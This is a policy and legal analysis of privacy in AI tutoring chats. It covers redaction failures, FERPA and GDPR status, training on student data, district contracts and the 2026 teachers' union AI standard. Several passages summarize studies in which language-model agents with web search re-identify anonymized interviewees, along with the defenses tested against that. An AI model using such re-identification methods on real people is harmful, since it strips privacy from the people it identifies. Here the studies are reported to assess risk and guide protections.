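Students' chats are hard to redact with ordinary software. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, audited 1,000 math sessions from a US platform that had already redacted them with a system based on Presidio, a widely used Microsoft tool. They used a language model to look for mistakes and refined its instructions after checking samples of its work. It found 201 messages with identifying details that the platform had missed, including 159 names. In their simulated examples, Presidio catches "hey Olivia" but misses "hey olivia".

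The platform had also removed a lot of math. In about 65 percent of the messages it redacted, it took out something it should have left alone, such as a long decimal that it labeled as a driver's license number. Fractions can look like dates, so the software could delete the girl's 1/2 and 1/3 while leaving her name in place.

Million Tutoring Moves built a better system by fine-tuning two small language models on tutoring transcripts in which people had marked the identifying details. The models look for names, ages, addresses, schools, dates, phone numbers and similar items, and the software replaces each one with a realistic substitute. If the system misses a real name, readers can't easily tell it from the invented ones around it, although they might spot it if a student seems to have two names.

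In a test on 100 transcripts, the system found 97.7 percent of the identifying details, and 91.2 percent of what it flagged was actually identifying. But the test transcripts probably weren't UPchieve chats. They averaged about 5,100 tokens (words or pieces of words), while those in the dataset average 389. *Redact or Keep?* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, also describes a test set of exactly the same size, taken from a platform that offers scheduled lessons, whereas UPchieve's tutoring is on demand.

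Zhang and colleagues also tested the same kind of system on a platform with short, question-focused sessions, which seem more like UPchieve's, and it found 97 percent of the identifying details. If UPchieve's students revealed such details as often as students on that platform, the public dataset would still contain between 80 and 230 real identifying details, mostly names. The lower figure assumes a constant rate per word, and the higher one a constant rate per session. This rough estimate suggests that a few percent of the 4,654 sessions could contain a real detail.

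Even a system with a perfect score could replace the girl's name and school but leave her remark about her parents as she typed it. The list of details to remove has no category for a divorce, an illness or a parent's job.

### What FERPA requires

FERPA's rule on de-identified records, at 34 CFR 99.31(b), requires the party releasing them to reasonably determine that nobody can identify a student, whether from one release or several. In doing so, the party must take into account "other reasonably available information", as quoted in *Formalizing Privacy Laws for License Generation and Data Repository Decision Automation* (2019).

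Clarke describes this standard as removing a list of named identifiers. That description fits one of the two de-identification methods in HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, better than it fits FERPA. The HIPAA method lists 18 identifiers, and Kizilcec and colleagues used that list as one of their guides. A tutoring company that removed all 18 would still have to consider under FERPA whether the remaining information could identify someone.

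The test is still whether a reasonable person in the school community could identify the student without personal knowledge of the circumstances. This is stricter than asking whether a stranger could identify her, because people at a school know things the public doesn't. But the test disregards what the girl's best friend knows from being told about the divorce, and probably what her teacher knows from collecting the homework. The release might therefore be lawful even though both could recognize her at once.

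Suppose a district publishes thirty transcripts from sixth graders at one of its schools, with the names removed. One student writes that she missed last night's homework because her parents are getting divorced and she was at her father's. If the divorce is common knowledge at the school and no other sixth grader is in the same position, that sentence probably identifies her. The district would have to remove the sentence or get consent.

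In a national dataset that names no school, the same sentence could describe thousands of children, and nobody could identify her with reasonable certainty. That would change if she had also mentioned that she was a twin, had just moved from Alaska and had a father who coached the wrestling team. None of these facts is a name or a number, but together they might fit only one family. Software that checks each phrase separately could leave all three in the transcript.

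The observatory also plans to add audio, video and traces of whiteboard activity to its collection in later releases. A classmate who couldn't recognize the girl from her typing might recognize her voice in a recording, then find her text transcript by looking for the same math problems.

### Experiments on identifying people from text

Language models have made it much easier to identify people from what they write or say. The AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI. Its interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that their answers would not be "personally attributed" to them. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), Tianshi Li used a language model with web search to match scientists' descriptions of their projects to published papers. Li identified 6 of the 24 interviewees who had mentioned a specific project.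 *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) applied Li's method to all 1,250 interviews and found 53 for which verifiable evidence pointed to the interviewee or to a small group that included them.

Nobody outside Anthropic had a list of the right answers, so these studies couldn't fully measure how often the models were wrong. Wen and Li (*AgentDoxx*, 2026) solved this by having a language model write 822 invented interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on the Reddit forum r/IAmA and linked to pages about their work. They removed names and other direct identifiers, then asked AI models to identify each person. Most of the models could make up to ten web searches per interview.

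The five best configurations identified the right person in 47 to 48 percent of interviews. For the six strongest configurations, the answers the models marked as high-confidence were correct 89 to 97 percent of the time, so an attacker could discard the lower-confidence guesses.

Wen and Li next tested defenses on 143 interviews that at least one model had solved. Masking names, places and similar items with Presidio reduced the average success rate from 75 to 62 percent, and at least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of the interviews. Replacing revealing facts with false ones worked better, lowering the average to 34 percent. For a tutoring transcript, that might mean changing the divorce to a family trip, which would protect the girl but spoil the transcript for anyone studying how tutors respond to distress.

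These rates don't apply directly to schoolchildren. Wen and Li chose adults who had put details about themselves online, and a 12-year-old usually has a much smaller public record. Many tutoring sessions also contain little besides math. Most of the UPchieve students would be far harder for a stranger with a search engine to identify than a scientist who describes a published experiment.

The greater danger for a child comes from people nearby. A classmate's parent may have a team roster and a school newsletter, know the neighborhood gossip, and could ask a model to compare all of it with a transcript. FERPA's reference to reasonably available information seems to cover this material. It should arguably cover more each year, as anyone becomes able to run searches that once took a patient investigator. A district that made a sound determination in 2022 can't take the data back if it would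 decide differently now.

A school community also has more of a student's writing. Habits of spelling, tone and phrasing can reveal an author after the names are gone, and a teacher who has read the girl's essays all year might recognize hers without software. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*. Their system uses a language model to rewrite each student's forum post in the general style of similar students. The rewritten posts were harder to attribute to their authors than the originals, but the researchers don't claim a formal guarantee of privacy.

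Re-identifying a student is easiest for anyone who has the original logs. They can search the logs for an unusual phrase from the edited version, as Lison and Anderson (2025) point out in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*. A district employee who pasted the girl's sentence about her father into the tutor's search box would find her account immediately. Lison and Anderson propose having a language model reword any phrase that appears in too few documents. Deleting the original logs would also work, but her parents could then no longer inspect them.

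These findings make some promises of anonymity look too confident. The creators of the elementary school dataset wrote in 2022 that recovering the identities of its students and teachers was "not possible". The Constructive Dialogue Institute's *Privacy Data Use and FERPA in Personalized Practice* says that stored chat transcripts cannot be traced to individual students because the institute collects no names or email addresses. That may be true of the account data, but students can still type identifying details into the chat. Elhaimeur and Chrisochoides (2026), who built an AI tutor for a graduate course at Old Dominion University, are more careful. They warn in *ITAS* that chats are harder to anonymize than grades, because what a student asks or admits not understanding can identify them. Their trial had five students, so the instructor may have been able to recognize them even with codes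 in place of names.

### Whether a vendor may train on identifiable chats

Fine-tuning a model on tutoring chats usually takes four steps:

1. The company copies the chats into a training file and divides them into examples. Each example has some context, such as the conversation so far, and a target, which is the message the model should learn to write.
2. The software has the model predict the target one piece at a time and measures how far off it was.
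3. It adjusts the weights so that the real target becomes more likely, and repeats this for every example, often going through the whole file more than once.
4. The company saves the new weights and puts the model into its product.

The choice of training target affects student privacy. A company training a tutor would normally use the tutor's replies as targets and the student's messages as context. A company building a simulated student, perhaps to test its tutor, would use the student's messages as targets. The model would then be trained to reproduce those messages, which makes it more likely to repeat the student's words.

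FERPA's regulations don't mention model training, so whether tutoring transcripts may be used for it depends on the limits on how school officials may use records. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Student Data Privacy Guidance*, which Stanford publishes for tutoring programs, summarizes the permitted uses as "educational purposes directed by the school".

If the district asks the company to tune a tutor on its students' mistakes, and only that district uses the tuned tutor, the training is probably part of the service. A human tutor employed by the district would also learn from past sessions. The district should still be able to have the tuned model deleted when the contract ends.

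Companies more often want to improve a product they sell to everyone. The vendor can fairly argue that the girl benefits from a better tutor and that no software company could operate without learning from its users. But the district shared the records so the company could teach the district's students. The district wouldn't otherwise have its own employees teach children in other districts, and it has little control over the improved model once it is in general use. Calling this "product improvement" in the contract probably doesn't bring it within the school official exception. The company would have a stronger case for checking samples of the girl's chats for errors in the service she was using.

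Training a separate product on the chats, or giving them to another company to train its own models, is a new purpose. The district would need a parent's written consent to that particular use, so a general permission slip for classroom technology wouldn't be enough.

All of this assumes that FERPA protects the chats. In Nevada, or anywhere a court decides that the vendor holds the chats for itself, the vendor might owe the district only what their contract and other laws require.

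A company can avoid most of these questions by removing identifying information before it trains. According to *TeachLM* (2025), the tutoring company Polygence removed identifying information, including details of tutors' backgrounds and opinions, from transcripts on its internal servers before training its own model. A vendor that does this has to be able to defend its removal process, because a name left in the training file is still personal information.

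### The studies exception

FERPA also lets schools share identifiable records without consent with organizations that conduct certain studies for them, including studies to improve instruction (34 CFR 99.31(a)(6)). The school and the organization must have a written agreement specifying the study's purpose, scope and duration and the information to be shared. The organization may use the information only for the study, must keep anyone else from identifying students, and must destroy the identifiable information once it is no longer needed for the study.

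This could cover an experiment in which a district asks a university to fine-tune a tutor on last year's fractions sessions, give it to half of this year's sixth graders, and see whether they learn more than the others. The training would be part of a study done for the district to improve instruction.

FERPA's studies exception wouldn't cover ordinary commercial training just because a company called it research. A company that puts the model into its product and never reports to the district has not conducted a study on the district's behalf. The exception also requires the company to destroy the student data, which is hard to reconcile with keeping a model trained on it. Even if the company deleted the transcripts on time, the district would have good reason to ask it to delete the model too if the model could still reproduce parts of them.

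The exception can't support a public release like Million Tutoring Moves, because anyone can download it. It might support earlier work, such as labeling names to train a detector, which may require people to read transcripts with the names still in them. The platform wouldn't share unredacted sessions with Zhou and colleagues, who were testing existing tools rather than training a detector, so they had a language model replace the redactions with invented details and ran their tests on the result.

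### Whether model weights can be a student's record

The weights of a model tuned on thousands of students' chats are probably not "directly related" to the girl, so they are not ordinarily her education record. A parent would have a better argument in two situations. In the first, the company trains a separate piece of the model for each student. A common method called LoRA leaves the main model unchanged and trains a small add-on file. If the company trained such a file on the girl's chats alone, saved it under her account and loaded it whenever she logged in, the file would be about one student and would affect how the software taught her, much like a memory file that people can't read.

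In the second case, the shared model can repeat what she wrote. If someone enters the start of her message and the model fills in the details about the divorce and the night at her father's, the weights contain that information in some usable form. Her parents could compare the model to a compressed file, which is also unreadable until software opens it. The company could answer that nobody keeps the model as a record of her, and a court that required intent to keep records on a specific student would probably agree. If the school printed the output and put it in her file, it would be easier to classify as an education record.

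How often this would happen with a tutoring model is uncertain. Niousha, Kang and Norouzi (2026), in *INSIDE the Student's Mind*, fine-tuned several models to imitate students in a Berkeley programming course, using 6,911 pieces of code from 445 students. They measured how closely the models' code resembled real students' code in length, style and mistakes, but not how often the models copied a particular student's code. Many beginners make the same errors, so a model that says 1/2 plus 1/3 is 2/5 hasn't necessarily memorized the girl's session.

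Wen and Li's experiment offers indirect evidence that weights can hold information about individuals. With web search turned off, three models identified 15 to 28 percent of the interviewees from what they had learned in training, while a smaller model identified 2.8 percent. But those people had public pages about their lives, and their stories may have appeared in the training data many times, whereas the girl's remark would appear in one chat among thousands. Deleting the source therefore doesn't necessarily remove the information from a model, but the experiment didn't measure how often models could identify students.

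A vendor could measure the rate itself. Before training, it could add invented sentences to the file, such as a made-up student's remark about a made-up town. Afterward, it could give the model the start of each sentence and count how many the model completes. A district could ask for the results before agreeing to any training. Few completions would be reassuring, though a determined user might still extract more than the test did.

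For a parent, the training file matters more than the model's weights. If the file still identifies the girl, it is another copy of her transcript, and if the transcript is an education record, the copy should be one too. The company can search the file and print her part. Asking the model about her is a poor substitute, because its answer may be false or leave out something that a different question could elicit.

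Correcting or deleting the student's information has to be done in each copy. Suppose the file includes a machine-written note that she is anxious about math, and the school agrees to remove it. Editing the file doesn't change a model already trained on it, so the company would have to retrain from an earlier version. FERPA doesn't expressly require retraining, although the Edmodo settlement shows that the federal government can get a model deleted under other laws. European regulators consider separately whether a model is anonymous.

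A district that may want to remove one student's chats later should require the vendor to record which chats it used to train each version of the model. Without that record, the vendor can't tell parents whether their child's chats were included.

### Projects that asked students first

Some university projects have asked students for permission. At Berkeley, students submitting code could choose whether to receive feedback from an AI tutor. Researchers then asked those who chose the tutor for permission to use their data, and students got the tutor either way. The researchers trained only on the work of students who agreed, after removing names and email addresses. The companies whose models ran the tutor could not keep the data or train on it.

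Arizona State gave students less choice. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?*, Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues (2026) studied 142,526 questions that 309 students put to an AI tutor in a cybersecurity course. Students had to agree to the collection and analysis of their chats before they could use the tutor. They gave separate consent for a survey and for linking their survey answers to their chats and grades.

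Polygence relied on its terms of use and privacy policy, excluded people who had opted out, and told participants at the start of each call that it was recording. It also barred its service providers from training their own models on the data. This gave people notice and a way to refuse, but failing to opt out does not meet FERPA's written consent rule.

The Berkeley approach would suit the fractions tutor best, except that the 12-year-old's parents would have to sign for her, whereas college students can consent for themselves under FERPA. The form should ask about training separately from tutoring, and refusing should carry no penalty for her. It should also tell her parents that they can withdraw her transcripts before training starts, but that the company may be unable to remove her words from a finished model.

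## District contracts and the teachers' unions' 2026 AI standard

A school district can use its contract with a tutoring company to settle questions that FERPA leaves open, such as how long the company keeps students' chats and whether it may train a model on them. Many US districts use a standard contract that treats student data as education records but has no terms about AI. In September 2026, Microsoft signed a stricter set of terms that it had negotiated with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the country's second-largest teachers' union. Anthropic signed in November. Those terms cover prompts, replies and memory files, but a district has to ask for them.

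### The national data privacy agreement

The Student Data Privacy Consortium, a group of schools, states and software companies, publishes the National Data Privacy Agreement. The agreement is for districts without the lawyers or money to negotiate, and for companies that would otherwise need separate contracts with more than 13,000 districts, according to *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025), a guide from the consortium's parent organization, the Access 4 Learning Community. Districts and companies have signed more than 222,000 of the consortium's standard agreements since 2016, according to EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)*. The current version, 2.2, dates from November 2025.

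A company that signs the standard version of the agreement with one district must also sign a general offer, which any other district in the state can accept by adding its own signature. If the girl's district signed this version with the fractions tutor's company, a small district nearby could get the same protections without negotiating. But if her district insisted on its own changes, the agreement would be "district-modified," and no other district could join it unless the state's alliance of districts had approved or allowed the changes. Even then, the company could decline to offer the terms to others.

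The agreement also lets a company add products. If a company that sells math exercises notified a district that it now has an AI tutor, the contract would cover the tutor unless the district objected in writing within 30 days. The district wouldn't have to use the tutor, and the contract would protect the chats of any students who did. But an administrator who overlooked the notice might not know that the company had started collecting chats.

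The current *Standard Student Data Privacy Agreement*, which the lawyer Mark Williams wrote with consortium members, defines student data as anything descriptive of a student that the company has "gathered, created, or inferred" for a school purpose, or that the school or a family has provided. The word "inferred" covers an AI tutor's note such as "anxious about math", which does not fit neatly under OpenAI's own student data agreement. The girl's transcript, dashboard summary, memory file and safety alert are all student data under this definition, and so is telemetry until the company removes everything that identifies her.

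The agreement has a separate term, "student-generated content", for what students create in a product, and its examples include essays, creative writing and pictures. A student's messages to the tutor fit the general wording, though chats aren't among the examples. The tutor's replies don't fit, because the student didn't create them. Companies can give families a copy of student-generated content directly, and the family's copy then stops being student data. A parent who asks the company for anything else has to go through the district, and the company has up to 30 days to answer the district.

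### Whether calling chats education records makes them so

Under the national agreement, student data "shall constitute Education Records" for the contract and for federal, state and local law. But a district and a company can't change FERPA's meaning by contract. The agreement also defines "education records" as FERPA does, so a court would still have to decide whether anyone had maintained the girl's transcript for the school.

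The clause may still help her parents. It would be awkward for the district to tell her father that the transcript is not an education record after signing a contract that says it is. In Nevada, the state supreme court left room for a district to designate AI text as an education record, so a parent's lawyer could argue that signing the contract was the designation. The district would answer that the form it signed puts the same label on every click in every app, and that the court also wanted a designated person to keep the record in a designated place. The district might well win, but this is probably the best argument a Nevada parent has.

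A contract stating that chats are never education records would carry little weight with the U.S. Department of Education and wouldn't bind the girl's parents, who didn't sign it.

### AI terms that states, districts and companies add

EdLaw's *NDPA v2.2 Standard* notes that version 2.2 doesn't contain the words "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", but the agreement's general limits still apply. A company may use student data only to perform the service or as the district instructs, which should prevent it from training a product for other customers on identifiable chats. However, it may use de-identified data for research and to improve its own educational products, even after the contract ends, if the de-identification method meets federal guidance or standards. This permission is probably the agreement's weakest point for an AI tutor, because redaction software still misses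 some names in tutoring transcripts.

Some states and districts have written their own terms:

- California's version has an exhibit, CITE's *CA-NDPA Exhibit G* (2024), in which the company declares what it uses AI for and which student data it collects in doing so. CITE is an association of the state's school technology staff.
- A Colorado agreement published by Wilson Language (2026), a reading program company, forbids using student data to train AI models. If it defines student data as the national agreement does, the company could still train on de-identified chats.
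- Prince George's County Public Schools' *Artificial Intelligence Declaration Addendum*, from Maryland, requires companies to disclose which models they use, where the training data came from, where they store data and how they improve the model. Los Angeles could have used such answers when a former engineer questioned where its chatbot was sending prompts.

A contract can also leave chats partly unprotected by accident. A template from the North Carolina Department of Public Instruction protects "user content" but excludes "Provider system generated data such as log files." The girl's messages are user content, but a company could argue that its system generated the tutor's replies and the teacher's summary. The drafters probably meant server logs, and a district using the template should add a sentence limiting the exclusion to those logs.

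Companies sometimes use their own agreements. OpenAI's, which is in the consortium's registry, designates the company a school official but doesn't label all student data as education records. It lets OpenAI use de-identified data for any purpose that privacy laws allow. It also requires OpenAI to dispose of student data when the agreement ends but doesn't specify how many days the company has to do so, whereas the national agreement gives companies 60 days.

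A district first has to decide which products need a contract. MOREnet, a Missouri technology network that serves schools, offers a checklist for this, which includes a yes-or-no question about whether the data create an educational record. Courts disagree about whether stored messages do, so a technology director would be wise to answer yes for any tutor that saves chats.

None of these protections apply if a teacher skips the checklist. The national agreement covers only the products it lists, so when a teacher adopts a tool alone, only the company's ordinary terms cover the chats. Even with an approved tool, teachers often cannot tell whether what they upload could be used to train the next model, according to Sparks (2026) in *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI*.

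### What the 2026 standard counts as student data

The National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a contract between the academy and each company that signs it. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) set up the academy in 2025 to train teachers to use AI, with $23 million from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the union was bargaining with companies that fund its training. Education Week (2026) reported in May that the companies had been slow to accept the terms because they would have to change their products, which suggests that the terms are more than a formality.

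The standard defines student data as "any information that is directly related to an identifiable student." Its examples include prompts, AI replies tied to a student, memory files, patterns of behavior, device identifiers and metadata. The definition keeps FERPA's "directly related" test but omits its requirement that someone maintain the information for a school. The girl's transcript, the summary, the memory file and the alert are therefore protected as soon as they exist, whether or not a school official files them.

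Most of the rules apply to "covered data", which includes teachers' and administrators' data as well as students'. A teacher's own notes on a reading group would count, as would anything about a student that the teacher pasted into a chat.

### The training ban and its exceptions

A company that signs may not use covered data to train, fine-tune, benchmark or otherwise improve any AI model. The ban has no end date, and it applies to data the company collected before signing. It also covers de-identified data, which the national agreement lets companies use to improve their products. Artificial data generated from students' chats is covered too, a point the Edmodo order left unclear.

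Unlike the Edmodo order, the standard doesn't require a company to delete a model it trained in violation of the ban. It also doesn't address models the company had already trained on students' chats before it signed. A district could ask a court to stop further training, but to have the model deleted, it would have to persuade the court that deletion was an appropriate remedy.

The ban has an exception for safety and security. A company may process covered data to detect or prevent harm such as self-harm, grooming, bullying, threats of violence or a security attack. It must use as little data as it reasonably can, keep the data only as long as that purpose requires, and be able to prove it met these conditions. It may also use the data to improve a safety filter.

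This exception could apply to what the girl wrote about her parents. The filter flagged a remark about divorce that may have needed no response, and engineers need examples of false alarms to make a filter more accurate. The company could keep her sentence to train the filter, but not the tutor. It could keep the sentence even after the district had ordered her chats deleted, because the deletion rules contain the same exception. The standard allows safety functions to be part of a larger model, which makes it harder for an outsider to check that nothing learned from her sentence improved the tutoring. If asked, a senior company officer must confirm in writing each year that nothing did.

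Telemetry is the other exception. The standard defines it as technical and operational data that the company has de-identified so that nobody could reasonably link it to a student or teacher. Companies may use it for debugging, security and "product improvements", but not to train generative models, profile students or personalize replies. A chat transcript isn't technical data even with the names removed, so a company shouldn't be able to reclassify it as telemetry. A record of the time spent on each problem is a closer case, but it probably qualifies if it has no account number. Since the training ban covers only generative models, a company might use that record to train another kind of model, such as one that predicts how long a problem will take.

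Sparks raises the concern that someone could re-identify a student by combining scattered details. The risk is smaller for telemetry than for transcripts, as long as companies keep text out of the telemetry.

### Ownership, memory and deletion

Under the standard, all covered data belongs to the school customer and its students. The company can't sell it, use it for advertising or develop products with it, except as the telemetry rules allow. This ownership supports the argument that the company holds the chats on the school's behalf. It doesn't by itself make a chat an education record, since a district also owns documents that aren't about students, such as lunch menus.

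The standard requires more control over memory than school products have usually offered. If a district's product has a memory feature, each student must be able to read, in plain language, what it has saved about her, erase it permanently and use the product with memory turned off. For younger students, a parent can do this through the district. The company can't require a student to have a memory file to use the service. The district must turn off any memory feature that its own deletion settings or equivalent controls don't cover.

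If the file wrongly describes the girl as anxious about math, the standard lets her erase the note but doesn't entitle her to have it corrected. FERPA's amendment process could provide for correction if the file is an education record. However, her right to erase the file might weaken the claim that it is an education record, because a district could argue that a file a 12-year-old can delete at any moment is not an institutional record. If she erased it while her father's request to see it was open, the district could violate FERPA's rule against destroying requested records. Districts should be able to pause erasure in that situation, and the standard's exception for legally required retention appears to allow it.

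Districts set how long the company keeps prompts and replies. After a district orders deletion, the company has 180 days to remove the data from its active systems. The wording doesn't rule out starting the backup schedule only once the active copy is deleted, so backups could last up to another 180 days. The national agreement's 60-day limit is much better for students. A district that already has that limit keeps it, because the standard can't reduce protections in an existing contract.

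Districts can export their data for free in common formats such as CSV or PDF, at any time while the standard applies and for at least 30 days afterward. A district could therefore answer a parent's request even if its relationship with the company had ended. Companies must also keep access logs for at least 180 days, which would have been long enough to cover the August intrusion at PowerSchool.

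A district can choose to have the company store nothing after a session, which leaves the company with no transcript to produce. The standard makes the academy responsible for keeping its own records in that case. If a district likewise kept its own log of students' chats, that would be a very clear example of the intentional step the Nevada court looked for.

### What a district can do if the company breaks the rules

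Once a district has added the standard's protections to its contract, it can enforce them itself. It can end the contract over a serious violation that the company doesn't fix, and seek damages or any other remedy the contract and the law allow. The company must report a confirmed or reasonably suspected data breach within 72 hours.

The academy has weaker enforcement powers. It must first consult the company and allow reasonable time to fix the problem, though it can go to court immediately to stop continuing harm or prohibited training. If the company still doesn't comply, the academy can remove it from the standard and announce the removal, usually after giving the company five business days to comment on the announcement. A large company would dislike the publicity, but removal alone would not get a student's chats deleted.

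The standard gives families no way to enforce its terms. Companies must publish plain-language guides for families, but only the academy can complain if the guides are poor. Parents whose district never asked for the protections can rely only on the district's existing contract and the law.

### Who is left out

The standard applies to a district only if the district opts in. Microsoft's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, promises to make the protections available to every US district from November 1 and says that districts can add them without renegotiating their contracts. Some news reports gave the mistaken impression that all of Microsoft's school customers would be covered automatically from that date. A Microsoft executive told Keierleber, in *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into Its AI for Schools*, that about two dozen districts had expressed interest by early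 December. That is a tiny share of US districts, though the offer had been open for only a month.

The standard also covers only generative AI products that a company designs and markets mainly for education and that people log in to under a school's contract. It excludes general-purpose software for office work, search, cloud computing and programming, even when a school licenses it. Microsoft's Learning Zone, which shows teachers what students are doing in class, would probably qualify if it uses generative AI. Copilot Chat is harder to classify because Microsoft offers versions of it to offices as well as schools, so a district should get Microsoft to state in writing whether the standard covers it.

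The fractions tutor is an educational product, but these agreements probably wouldn't cover it because its maker hasn't signed them. If the maker rented a model from Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft could describe that service as a general-purpose product. Protection for the girl's chats would then depend on the tutoring company's contracts with the district and with Microsoft.

For children under 13, the standard makes the district responsible for obtaining parental consent whenever the company handles data only on the district's instructions, which is how Microsoft describes its role. The standard improves on Edmodo's approach by requiring companies to provide a way to record which students have consent and to publish explanations of their products.

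The agreement expires after two years unless both sides renew it in writing, and a company can withdraw with 60 days' notice. Withdrawing shouldn't cancel terms that a district has already put in its own contract, and the bans on training and on selling data remain in force permanently. But the company might no longer have to offer the protections to a district that waits to opt in, so districts that want them have reason to ask soon.

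### Which companies have signed, and what critics say

Microsoft signed on September 7, 2026, and announced the agreement two days later. Anthropic's version took effect on November 10. AFT (2026) described Anthropic's version as enforceable in thousands of schools, and Modan (2026), in *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*, reported that its terms would apply to Anthropic's existing agreements with districts. Anthropic's signed text, also published as the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), uses the same definition of student data as Microsoft's and the same process for districts to request the protections. A district should therefore request them rather than assume it is covered.

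Claude for Teachers has no student accounts, so the agreement matters mostly for what teachers type or upload about students. Teachers still need the district's authorization to upload identifiable information.

OpenAI and Google don't appear to have joined by early December. *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that AFT president Randi Weingarten said in September that OpenAI had "expressed willingness", and that OpenAI confirmed it was in talks. Weingarten had also told Google about the Microsoft agreement before announcing it, hoping Google would sign. Google is the dominant supplier of classroom technology in the United States, so its absence leaves a large gap in the standard's coverage.

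Josh Golin, who runs the children's online safety group Fairplay, thinks the protections are meaningful but will work only if every major company accepts them. He told the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students* (2026), that he feared schools would treat good privacy terms as a reason to use a product. Common Dreams also quotes him as saying the deal places "an unfair burden on schools". He wants laws that attorneys general and families could enforce. Kelly Clancy, a New York parent who campaigned for a moratorium on classroom AI, called the standard "a giant nothingburger" because it did too little about AI's effects on children's learning and well-being.

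Microsoft replies that companies have to act until lawmakers do, and that districts can enforce these promises in court. Weingarten also wants the safeguards put into law, so both sides accept that a contract is a substitute for legislation. Golin's point about the burden on schools is hard to answer when so few districts have asked for the terms. Clancy's criticism is largely about whether there is evidence that students learn. Better rules for storing the girl's chats wouldn't show that she learned any fractions, and the standard's promised independent study is about whether AI products work fairly for different groups of students.

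### New York, Los Angeles and Google

The country's two largest school districts restricted student use of AI shortly before Microsoft signed. New York City announced a one-year moratorium on AI tools for elementary and middle school students. Sparks reports that it also covers most high schools. Los Angeles followed with a one-year restriction that extends through high school. Both districts plan to audit their educational technology contracts, including for data privacy.

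These limits gave companies a strong reason to reassure districts, but the negotiations were already months old, according to the AFT. Even after the agreement, Michael Mulgrew, president of the union's New York affiliate, still supports the moratorium and wants trained teachers to examine the products before the city considers lifting it.

A moratorium stops new chats but doesn't delete old ones. If the girl had used the tutor in New York last spring, the company might still hold her transcript and memory file even though she could no longer log in. An audit would be a good time to find out what companies have kept, offer copies to families and order the rest deleted.

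Districts have less bargaining power with Google. Los Angeles officials turned off the AI summaries in Google search results on school devices. Google has said that districts that opt out of its AI features will lose access to its search engine. Members of Congress have asked federal agencies to investigate that condition.

The AFT standard might not prevent this even if Google signed it. The standard requires companies to let districts turn educational AI products on or off and manage new features that collect data. But it excludes search, along with other general-purpose products, and no clause expressly forbids a company from withdrawing one product because a district has refused another. The closest rule forbids companies from making a memory file a condition of service.

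Google's condition could also affect whether students' chats count as education records. If a district turned on the AI features only to keep search, it would be hard to say that the district intended to maintain Gemini's logs.

### Contract clauses for the six items

A district can use its contract with the company to remove most of the uncertainty about the girl's session before she logs in. The contract should state that the company stores her data on the district's behalf and name the official responsible for it, since the Nevada court wanted a designated custodian. It should also label each item separately, because people could object that a district using one label for everything hadn't considered any of it.

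| Item | What the contract should provide | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Transcript | The company keeps it under her account until a fixed date after the school year and gives the district the full text, including the tutor's replies | A strong case for an education record until deletion |
| (b) Dashboard summary | The company saves the version the teacher saw | An education record that parents can inspect, instead of text that changes or disappears |
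| (c) Memory file | It includes inferences; the district can see, correct and delete every stored note, and pause deletion during a parent's request | An education record in most courts, with a way to fix errors |
| (d) Safety alert | The company sends it to a named counselor, who files it with a note of what the school did; any copy used to improve the filter has a deletion date | The filed alert is an education record, even if it was a false alarm |
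| (e) Telemetry | Anything with an account number or lasting identifier is student data; chat text never counts as telemetry | Protected while linked to her, and otherwise outside FERPA |
| (f) Fine-tuned model | No training on her chats, even de-identified, without a parent's separate written consent; the company deletes any model that breaks this rule | The model is not ordinarily her record; a training file that identifies her is student data |

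These clauses would give a Nevada judge evidence of what the district intended, and the company would owe the district the same duties whichever way the judge ruled. But the clauses wouldn't bind the court, and the judge might still call the transcript classwork.

They would also create work for the district, because parents could inspect and challenge every transcript. A short retention period, with notice to parents before deletion, would reduce that burden.

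If a district on its own added these clauses to the national agreement, its neighbors couldn't join the district-modified contract. If the state's alliance approved the clauses, the tutoring company could offer the same terms to every district in the state.

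## Student chats under the GDPR, from exam scripts to Microsoft 365 Education

The GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, has no category of education record. It protects personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identifiable person, and it binds both schools and companies. If the girl had her fractions session at a public school in Vienna, nobody would have to decide whether the school had "maintained" the transcript, because the GDPR covers anything about her that a computer stores. Only paper records have to belong to an organized filing system to be covered.

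European disputes are more often about who is responsible for a student's data. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. A school that assigns an AI tutor is normally the controller, and the tutoring company is its processor. If the company uses the chats for its own purposes, it becomes a controller too, and the student can make demands of it directly.

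### The accountant who wanted his exam script

In 2009, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam in strategic finance and management accounting for the fourth time. He challenged the result and lost, then asked the Institute of Chartered Accountants of Ireland for all the personal data it held about him. It sent him 17 documents but not his exam script. Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner told him that exam scripts weren't generally personal data, and used a provision for frivolous or vexatious complaints to decline to investigate. Three Irish courts ruled against him before the Supreme Court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

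In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. The court said that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to that person. Nowak's answers met all three tests. They showed what he knew and how he reasoned, the institute collected them to assess him, and the result could affect his career. It didn't matter whether the examiner knew whose script it was, because the institute could match the number on the cover sheet to his name. The court was interpreting the 1995 directive, but the GDPR, which replaced it, kept the wording the court relied on.

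On that reasoning, the girl's messages are her personal data. Her answer of 2/5 shows what she hasn't yet understood, and the software collects it to choose what to teach her next. A link through content alone is enough, so it doesn't matter that a tutoring session, unlike an exam, has no pass or fail result.

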